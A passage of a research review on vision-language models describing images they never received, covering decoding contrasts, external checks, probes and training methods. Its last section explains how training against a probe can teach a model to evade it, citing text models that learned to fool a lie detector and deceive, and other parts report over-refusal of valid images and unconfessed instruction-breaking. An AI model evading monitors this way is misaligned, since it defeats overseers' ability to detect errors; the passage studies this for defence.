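At a threshold of 0.25, the method halves the share of descriptions with an invented object. It also shortens descriptions from an average of 3.3 sentences to 1.5, which would help on its own. Among sentences that mentioned any object, Han and colleagues found invented objects in 6.7% of first sentences, 10.5% of second sentences and 19.9% of fourth or later sentences. By a rough calculation from these rates, cutting descriptions to the same average length without checking any evidence would leave an invented object in about 11% of them. The method achieves almost exactly the same rate, so a comparison with this kind of shortening is needed to tell whether the contrast contributes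 to the improvement.

Another of their experiments illustrates that an answer can depend on an image and still be wrong. For yes-or-no questions, they combined the model's ordinary preference for "yes" with measures of how much the image had changed that preference and how much it supported the things the question mentioned. On MME, a broad test, the combination raised LLaVA's score from 1,682 to 1,740. Using only the image's contribution lowered it to 703. That contribution is not enough to decide the answer, because an image can make "yes" more likely when "no" is still the better answer.

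Both groups found that the replacement for the image matters. Han and colleagues found that zeros and a plain black picture worked about equally well, while a randomly chosen photograph worked worst. This makes sense because another photograph may also contain a person or a table and so support the same claim. Thresholds will probably also have to vary by subject, because in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, having the image raised models' accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten domains.

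### Checks outside the model

A separate program can also make the comparison before it releases an answer. *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Asadi's group that uses such a check when interpreting heart tests. Its specialised models interpret electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance images. According to Asadi and colleagues, a coordinating program compares each model's response with the same model's responses to reworded questions, to altered inputs and to the question without an image. The individual models still gave mirage responses, but the rate for the whole system fell to zero and diagnostic accuracy did not fall.

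This kind of check is easiest when the image is missing. If the image never arrived, the original run and the run without an image have identical inputs, so their responses should agree and the program should detect the match. A miss rate of zero on missing images does not show that the check would catch an ungrounded claim about an image that did arrive.

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, it is harder to tell whether the answer depended on the image. A model might call an electrocardiogram normal after examining it and also call a missing one normal because most are. A program that rejected every unchanged answer would reject many correct reports of healthy hearts. Substituting an abnormal recording could help. If the model then reports a problem, its original answer probably depended on the recording.

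Miah uses a check that does not examine the model's answer. A separate image encoder, CLIP, measures how closely the question matches the picture at successive layers, and the system withholds the answer if the picture seems blank or unrelated to the question. The check lowered the rate of confident answers without relevant evidence to 7.5%, compared with 57% to 75% for models without it. It classified pictures correctly 83.5% of the time, so it would probably also reject some usable ones. The check can show that a photograph contains a banana, but not whether the model used the photograph to name the banana's colour.

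### Translating hidden states into text

A probe can detect only what its training labels define. Researchers can also translate a hidden state into words, which might reveal a problem nobody had thought to label. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the hidden state at a middle layer.

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, used this lens on the names of real and invented objects in image descriptions. They took the set S of the K most likely next words at the last layer and calculated how much probability each earlier layer gave to the same set:

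M(layer) = Σ p(word | layer), summed over the words in S

M rose earlier for real objects than for invented ones. The difference appeared in three models, was clearest around layers 20 to 30, and held for values of K from 20 to 80. This suggests that models settle later on invented objects. However, invented objects also tend to come later in a description, and unusual words might take longer to settle. Comparing real and invented objects with the same name and position would be more convincing.

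Other methods produce whole phrases or sentences. In Patchscopes (2024), researchers copy a hidden state into a separate prompt, and the model puts the state's content into words. LatentQA (2024) trains a model to answer open questions about another model's hidden states. Researchers could ask the trained model whether the model being studied has an image, or where it got the colour of the banana.

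The translator's answer may also be ungrounded. If its prompt mentions a banana, it could describe the hidden state as representing yellow just because bananas are yellow. Researchers can check for this much as they do with the image-removal contrast, by giving the translator the same question without the hidden state, or with the state from a different picture. If its description stays the same, the hidden state contributed little to it. Because translations can be ungrounded, they may be most useful for suggesting what a probe should look for. Researchers can then test those suggestions with labelled examples.

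### A design for a better probe

A better probe needs labels that do not depend on whether the model gives the same answer without the image. Changing what the image shows is a more direct test. Researchers could collect photographs of objects that come in several ordinary colours, such as mugs, cars and bananas at different stages of ripeness, and then take these steps:

1. Ask the model for the colour of an object, and save the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the answer begins.
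2. Recolour the object with an image editor and ask again. Also have the editor reproduce the photograph without changing anything, to measure how often the answer changes for unrelated reasons.
3. Label the first answer image-dependent if it changes with the colour. Label it ungrounded if it stays the same after several changes of colour and is also the answer that the model gives without the photograph.
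4. Train the probe on the saved state from the original photograph alone.

With these labels, "yellow" can count as image-dependent even when its image-removal contrast is 0.09, if the model outputs "green" when the banana changes to green. The labels are still imperfect because a model might use the image for an unexpected colour but rely on memory for an expected one, so the colours should all be ordinary.

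The training examples should include true and false answers under both labels. Otherwise the probe might learn to predict errors.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image-dependent | The model reads a green mug as green | The model reads an orange mug as red, and a navy one as black |
| Ungrounded | The model calls every banana yellow, and this one is | The model calls every banana yellow, but this one is green |

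Each colour word should be equally common under both labels, and so should small, blurred or partly hidden objects. The probe should then have to beat three simpler classifiers. The first would use only the words of the question and answer, the second the size and clarity of the object, and the third the model's confidence and the image-removal contrast. If the probe did no better, reading the hidden states would have added nothing.

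Further controls would use the three kinds of unhelpful image in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*: blank images, wrong images from the same domain and wrong images from another domain. The probe should classify confident claims about the requested object as ungrounded in all three cases, because a probe that did so only for blank images would be detecting blankness. It should not flag correct answers to ordinary text questions, which make no claim about an image.

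To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers could take two runs that gave the same answer, one image-dependent and one ungrounded, and swap the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. They would then record the answer and ask the model whether it had read the colour from the photograph. If the swap changed the answer, the probe would have detected some of the evidence behind it. If the swap changed only the model's report about the source, the probe would have detected something closer to a source label. If it changed neither, the probe could read the information but the model apparently would not be using it. As a control, swapping random parts of the same size should have no effect.

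The final test is whether a probe trained on the colours of mugs and cars also works on objects absent from its training data, then on counts and printed text, and then on charts and medical scans. The researchers should fix its threshold beforehand, because choosing a new one for each test would hide a failure to transfer. They should also report what share of its warnings are correct at a realistic rate of ungrounded claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are ungrounded, and the probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 ungrounded claims and 95 grounded ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

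## Training models to notice and report ungrounded claims

A probe lets someone else detect ungrounded claims without changing the model. Training might instead get the model to report them itself. People sometimes come to recognise a deficit they had overlooked, and what helps them seems to depend on why they overlooked it.

Many people with hemianopia accept their loss of vision once a test has demonstrated it. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* suggests a reason. The study in which 62% of patients were unaware of their deficit attributes most cases of unawareness to a failure to discover it, and only occasional ones to severe neglect or general cognitive impairment. Patients who have not discovered their deficit may be able to draw the right conclusion but lack the evidence. The test has to check where patients are looking, because they can bring a stimulus out of the blind area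 by moving their eyes. In *Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks*, Shibuki, Yokota and colleagues (2021) did this with a small object that vibrates at the fixation point. Participants can see the vibration only if they are looking straight at it, so trials with no other stimulus check their gaze.

Demonstrating the deficit often fails to persuade patients with Anton syndrome. The woman who described an exercise book held to her answer when her examiner questioned it, and Ferreira's patient insisted he had named the watch correctly. Patients who are unaware of paralysis can be equally hard to persuade. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, they often deny the problem right after failing to move, or say that they did move. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes how some people with neglect say they missed targets on a test because they were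 tired or the task was boring. Awareness usually improves with time, so a patient who accepts a deficit after a demonstration might have accepted it anyway. Only a comparison with patients who received no demonstration could show whether the demonstration helped.

### Training reality monitoring in schizophrenia

A trial tested whether practice can improve reality monitoring, although in patients with schizophrenia rather than blindness. In *Computerized cognitive training restores neural activity within the reality monitoring network*, Subramaniam, Luks and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 16 of 31 patients to 80 hours of exercises over 16 weeks, while the others played computer games for the same amount of time. The exercises trained hearing, vision and social cognition, and did not include the task that measured the outcome.

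UCSF's *Schizophrenia Patients' Ability to Monitor Reality May Be Helped by Computerized Training* (2012) describes the outcome task, which resembles the word-pair test that Ranjan and colleagues gave to language models. Patients read short sentences. Some were complete, such as "The chicken crossed the road", and others had a blank at the end for them to fill in. After 45 minutes, the patients saw pairs of nouns from the sentences and judged whether they had made up the second noun.

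The Hospitalist's *Computer Training Leads to Lasting Improvements in Schizophrenia* reports that the trained patients improved on this task (p = 0.03) while the games group did not (p = 0.89), and that the trained patients' advantage over the games group was significant. Each group had about 15 patients, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The trained patients also got better at recalling words after a delay. The monitoring task had a delay too, so part of the gain may have come from better memory.

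The evidence that the benefit reached daily life is weaker. Six months later, 25 of the patients returned, and those with more medial prefrontal activity after training had better social functioning. This is a correlation, and those patients may have differed in other ways. It does not support Subramaniam and colleagues' claim that the training improved quality of life. To support that claim, the trained group would have to function better than the games group. Two of the researchers also had ties to a company with a financial interest in such training.

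Later work has not settled the matter. Psychiatric News (2018) reports on a trial of metacognitive training, a brief therapy that teaches patients to recognise errors in their own thinking. Among 54 patients with delusions, it reduced delusional thinking more than general cognitive exercises did, and the improvement lasted six months. But the reported outcome is delusions, and a person can become less convinced of a delusion without getting better at telling imagined words from real ones. In *Establishing a Causal Role for Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Reality Monitoring*, Subramaniam, Kothare and colleagues (2020) compared magnetic stimulation with sham stimulation in healthy people. A trial registered at UCSF applies magnetic stimulation to people with schizophrenia, uses stimulation of a parietal site as the comparison, and includes daily functioning in its analysis.

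### Showing models blank and mismatched images

Telling a model that its image is missing is a demonstration that lasts for one conversation. A more permanent approach is to put such cases into the training data. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, each training question appears with four pictures: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (another chest X-ray, for example) and an unrelated one. The model learns to answer the question when it has the right picture and to decline otherwise:

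loss = ¼ × [loss(answer | right picture) + loss(decline | black picture) + loss(decline | similar wrong picture) + loss(decline | unrelated picture)]

Because the question stays the same, the model can only use the picture to decide whether to decline. The researchers made 12,000 examples from 3,000 questions in ten domains. They first trained the projector to match questions with their pictures, then used this loss to train small additions to the language model.

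They applied this recipe to ten models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the share of mirage responses changed as follows.

| Picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Similar but wrong | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The model also declined to answer more often when it had the right picture, with refusals rising from 2.6% to 14.8% of cases. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge labelled too many responses as mirages. When people labelled 420 responses, they agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels.

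The researchers retrained the model on different selections of examples to test which ones mattered. These figures come from a separate set of 500 questions and exclude the projector stage. The first three columns of numbers are mirage rates.

| Training examples | Black | Similar but wrong | Unrelated | Declined with the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
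| Right pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black pictures | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right pictures and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training only on questions paired with the right picture made the model much worse, most likely because it learned to give a short answer every time. Instructing the model to answer directly has a similar effect before training, raising its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%. Adding black pictures to the training data fixed the problem only for black pictures. Practice at declining unanswerable questions hardly helped with bad pictures, so a general willingness to decline does not explain the reduction in the mirage rate.

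The training carried over to new subjects. When the researchers removed one domain at a time from the training data and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. On MMStar, a test built separately, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed. But on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about pictures that are present, the trained model did no better than the original. It had learned to recognise when a picture does not fit the question, which would not help it catch a mistaken claim about something in a picture that does fit.

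A black image is also an imperfect substitute for a missing one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with the image removed, which is closer to the real situation, but this training may not be the only reason for GPT-5's lower failure rate.

It is still hard to tell whether training changes a habit or creates a missing comparison. Probes could distinguish right pictures from unsuitable ones with an AUC of up to 0.83 before training and 0.93 after it, so the model's hidden states already contained the information before training. Training may have made that information easier to read, but the researchers took the hidden states from the point where the model's response is determined. When a trained model is about to decline, its hidden state will reflect that, which could account for the increase even if the comparison itself did not improve.

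### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

In the schizophrenia trial, exercises in basic perception and thinking improved patients' performance on a monitoring task they had not practised. The equivalent for a model would be to train it to use images better and test whether it also starts to report when an image is missing.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a Qwen model that had learned by reinforcement, earning a reward for each correct answer. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture. The reward gave it no particular reason to look carefully, so the researchers added a second term:

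objective = reward for correct answers + γ × D(response with the picture ‖ response with the picture masked)

D measures how much the probability of the response changes when a random 60% of the picture is masked, and γ sets the weight of this term. A model scores well by giving correct answers that would have been less likely without the details of the picture.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. Most of the gain came from tests that depend heavily on the picture, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 59.4%. Accuracy on a counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, and misreadings of pictures fell by 30.5%. The paper's largest gain in overall average accuracy, a relative 17.5%, is less informative because the comparison model had broken down late in training.

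Other methods refine the same idea. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measures the image's effect on each token separately, hiding the image tokens from the model's attention for the second calculation. *CPPO* (2026) uses two altered pictures, one without the relevant information and one that keeps it, so the model learns to respond to changes in that information and ignore other changes. The second picture is a sensible addition because a model that reacts to any change can score well on dependence without reading the picture correctly.

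Singla and colleagues changed the training questions rather than the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions that models can rarely answer without the image, and rewarded correct, properly formatted answers. On questions from new sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the training set. Training on rewritten versions of existing questions gave the best result. Questions written from the image alone are the hardest to guess without seeing it, but training on them helped less, so something other than dependence on the image may explain much of the gain.

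All of these results concern accuracy when the image is present. A model could read pictures better and still describe ones it never received, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives some evidence that this happens. Its projector training teaches the model to match a question with the right picture out of five. With this stage alone, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. The researchers also tried rewarding the advantage that a picture v gives to the correct answer a:

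A(v) = log p(a | v) − log p(a | black picture)

The training compares the right picture v₀ with the wrong ones:

exp A(v₀) / Σ exp A(vₖ) = p(a | v₀) / Σ p(a | vₖ)

The probability with the black picture appears in every term, so it cancels. The training therefore does not affect how the model responds to a black picture, and the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The term that Wang and colleagues use does not cancel. It can make the original answer less likely when most of the picture is masked, but it does not determine what the model should output instead, so the model could invent another answer. Unlike the patients, models probably need direct practice at reporting the problem.

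### Rewarding accurate confidence and admissions of error

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a text-only model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. They then subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

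Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The reward therefore favors both honest confidence and being right more often. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 with the usual reward to 0.03 with this one, with almost no loss of accuracy. This result is much better than that of the word-pair test, where feedback within a conversation did not make the models' confidence more useful.

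The same reward would not necessarily teach a model to report that an image is missing. GLM-5.2 answered 42.3% of the questions on MMMU-Pro correctly without the images. If it gave every answer with 42% confidence, it would be well calibrated without ever mentioning that the images were missing. It would receive an average reward of 0.42², or about 0.18, per question for these guesses, so a developer who wanted it to report the missing image would have to reward that report with more than 0.18.

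Developers can also reward a model separately for admitting faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They scored the report only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model could not increase its reward by hiding a fault. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The training explains only part of this result, because the model often confessed without it and its honesty improved modestly.

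That result is for text tasks. For images, the model could report which details it read from the picture. Scoring that report would require knowing whether the model did read each detail from the picture, and the recolouring test proposed for probes could show this. If the model calls a mug green and still calls it green after the mug is recoloured red, its report that it read the colour from the picture is false.

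### Training a model to report its hidden states

A report about a mug would be more trustworthy if it drew on the internal states that produced the answer. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 could name an idea added to its hidden states in about 20% of trials. To test whether a model can learn this directly, Fonseca Rivera (*Training Introspective Behavior*, 2025) added a concept's vector to the hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter language model at a single token and trained the model to report the concept. Detection of concepts outside the training data rose from 0.4% to 85%, and false reports when nothing had been added fell from 6.7% to zero.

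The result, again only for text, shows that a small model can learn to describe part of its hidden state in words. But an added vector is a strong, artificial disturbance. The difference between a colour read from a photograph and one supplied by expectation arises in the model's ordinary processing and may be much fainter. The model might also learn to answer from the wording of the question, as people do when they explain a choice they did not make.

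A visual version could use labels from recoloured photographs to train a model to report whether a colour came from the picture. Swapping hidden states, as proposed for probes, would then test whether the report describes the model's own processing. It would if it changed to match the swapped state. If it stayed the same, the report would be a guess based on which objects' colours the model usually gets from memory.

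### From a degraded image to a missing one

The partial-loss prediction, that people notice a loss of vision more easily when some vision survives, suggests another way to train a model. A developer could train it on damaged pictures, then test whether it reports when a picture is missing altogether. Damaged pictures might teach the model to compare the detail a question needs with the detail it has received, and a missing picture would then be the extreme case, where it has received none. Training on missing pictures alone could teach the model only to check for image tokens.

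Some evidence already supports the opposite direction. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* took the model trained on all four kinds of picture and tested it on damaged versions of the right picture, which it had not seen in training. The table shows how often it declined to answer.

| Damage to the right picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| Mild blur | 8.6% | 26.8% |
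| Moderate blur | 13.0% | 43.8% |
| Strong blur | 27.4% | 74.8% |
| A quarter covered | 13.2% | 41.6% |
| Half covered | 19.0% | 63.2% |
| Three quarters covered | 25.8% | 75.6% |

Training with useless pictures evidently made the model more sensitive to damaged ones, since its refusals increased far more for strongly blurred pictures than for clear ones. But a model that had only become more cautious could show the same pattern, because it would also decline most often where it was least sure. Declining more often also reduced correct answers on strongly blurred pictures, from 23.4% of questions with the original model to 14.8% with the trained one.

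An experiment to test both directions would need three groups of models, all starting from the same one.

| Group | Pictures in training | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Clear pictures, and others blurred, noisy or partly covered, but never completely | Answer while the answer is still legible, and otherwise report the damage |
| Missing | Clear pictures, and requests with the image removed | Answer, or report that there is no image |
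| Comparison | Clear pictures, some with questions that the picture cannot answer | Answer, or decline |

Each group should have the same number of examples and the same share of refusals, and every refusal should open with the same words. People would have to judge how much damage makes each answer illegible. The comparison group controls for practice at declining to answer, which is the main rival explanation.

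The main outcome would be how often each model confidently describes a picture when its input contains no image tokens. A second test would use black pictures. Before comparing the groups, the researchers should adjust every model so that it declines the same share of questions about clear pictures, say 5%. They would also need several training runs per group, because four runs of the same recipe in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* produced refusal rates for good pictures ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%.

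If the idea is right, the degraded group should describe missing pictures much less often than the comparison group. The degraded group should also transfer better to missing pictures than the missing group does to damaged ones. It would count against the idea if the degraded group did no better than the comparison group, with enough runs to rule out a difference of more than about five percentage points. It would also count against the idea if the degraded group's reports became more frequent as the damage increased but stopped when the image was missing. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL 32B behaved this way in Lan and colleagues' tests, choosing "unknown" for noisy pictures but never for missing ones. If that pattern persisted after training, the models would have learned to recognize noise, not to judge how much they could see.

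Pictures with one part removed would make a useful further test because their overall quality is good. In *MissingBench-Verified*, all nine models failed to report the missing part in 73 of the 452 edited pictures. When they were wrong, they more often called the part clearly visible than hard to see. A model that had learned to judge only sharpness would make the same mistakes, while one that compared what it expected with what the picture shows should make fewer. Testing the model on the unedited originals would show whether it had begun to report missing parts everywhere. The nine models answered at least 94% of those correctly.

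### Refusing by habit

A model can learn to refuse without monitoring anything. In a check on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, every refusal by the trained model was a sentence from its training data, such as one saying that the image "does not show what the question is asking about". A model could repeat that sentence because the question resembles ones it declined in training.

The best check is to keep the question and change only the picture. The researchers replaced the right picture with a similar wrong one for 500 questions. The fully trained model switched from answering to declining in 56.0% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the original model. It declined with both pictures in 27.4%. Most of what it learned therefore depended on the picture, but a substantial part did not. A stricter check would also ask the model, after each refusal, to describe what the picture shows. A model that had compared the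 picture with the question should be able to name the mismatch, such as a knee where the question asks about a chest.

### Refusing when the image is good

Fewer mirage responses are of little use if the model also stops answering legitimate questions. InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 13.5% after a first training run and 2.9% after a second. However, the share of questions about the right picture that it declined rose from 6.2% to 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35.9%.

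This is the same trade-off as in the threshold model of reality judgements. The researchers could move the threshold after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced refusals of good pictures from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 54.0%, but it also raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. Two training runs whose mirage rates had differed by 8.1 points differed by at most 2.7 points once their refusal rates matched, so much of the original gap came from how readily each model refused.

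Developers should therefore report mirage and refusal rates together, at several thresholds, and compare a trained model with simpler methods at the same refusal rate. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate program that withholds answers when the picture and question do not match had a mirage rate of 10.0% at the same refusal rate. Training was better mainly because it preserved more correct answers, 54.0% compared with 48.0%. Its advantage was clearer in other models, where its mirage rate was significantly lower than the program's in 8 of 9 comparisons. Prompting was worse, because an instruction to decline when appropriate reduced mirage responses to 7.0% but made the model refuse 38.0% of good pictures.

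### Training against a probe

A developer with a good probe for ungrounded claims might be tempted to use it as a training signal and penalise the model whenever the probe gives a warning. This could ruin the probe. A linear probe calculates a score from a hidden state h:

score = w · h + b

Training can lower the probe's score by making the model rely more on the picture, or by shifting h a short distance against the direction w, which changes little else. In the second case, the model would still make the same ungrounded claims, but the probe would no longer detect them.

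A measure based on masking images has had a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues doubled the weight of their image-dependence term from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy collapsed from 49.9% to 34.4%, below the 47.9% it reached without the term. A collapsed 7-billion-parameter model produced unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning. Larger models collapsed more easily, and a completely black comparison picture caused collapse faster than a partly masked one. Extra terms that kept the model's word choices from becoming too random prevented collapse when the image-dependence term had a moderate weight, but not at 0.04.

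That failure was easy to notice because accuracy fell, but a model might learn to evade a probe without losing accuracy. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained text-only models with a detector that read their hidden states for signs of lying. In some settings the models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. They became honest when the detector caught a high enough share of lies or when the training kept them close to their original behaviour. Training on a monitoring signal can therefore work, but a developer would have to verify that the conditions for success hold.

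The safest course is to keep the probe out of training and use it only to monitor the finished model. A developer who does train on it should set aside a second way to measure the same thing. New probes trained on the altered model would show whether the information had moved to another direction in the hidden states, but they could miss information that had become harder to read. The deciding check should therefore not use hidden states. The developer could recolour the mugs and bananas again and count how often the model's answers follow the change. If the original probe now rarely gives warnings but the answers follow the colours no better than before, the training has made the probe ineffective without reducing the ungrounded claims.
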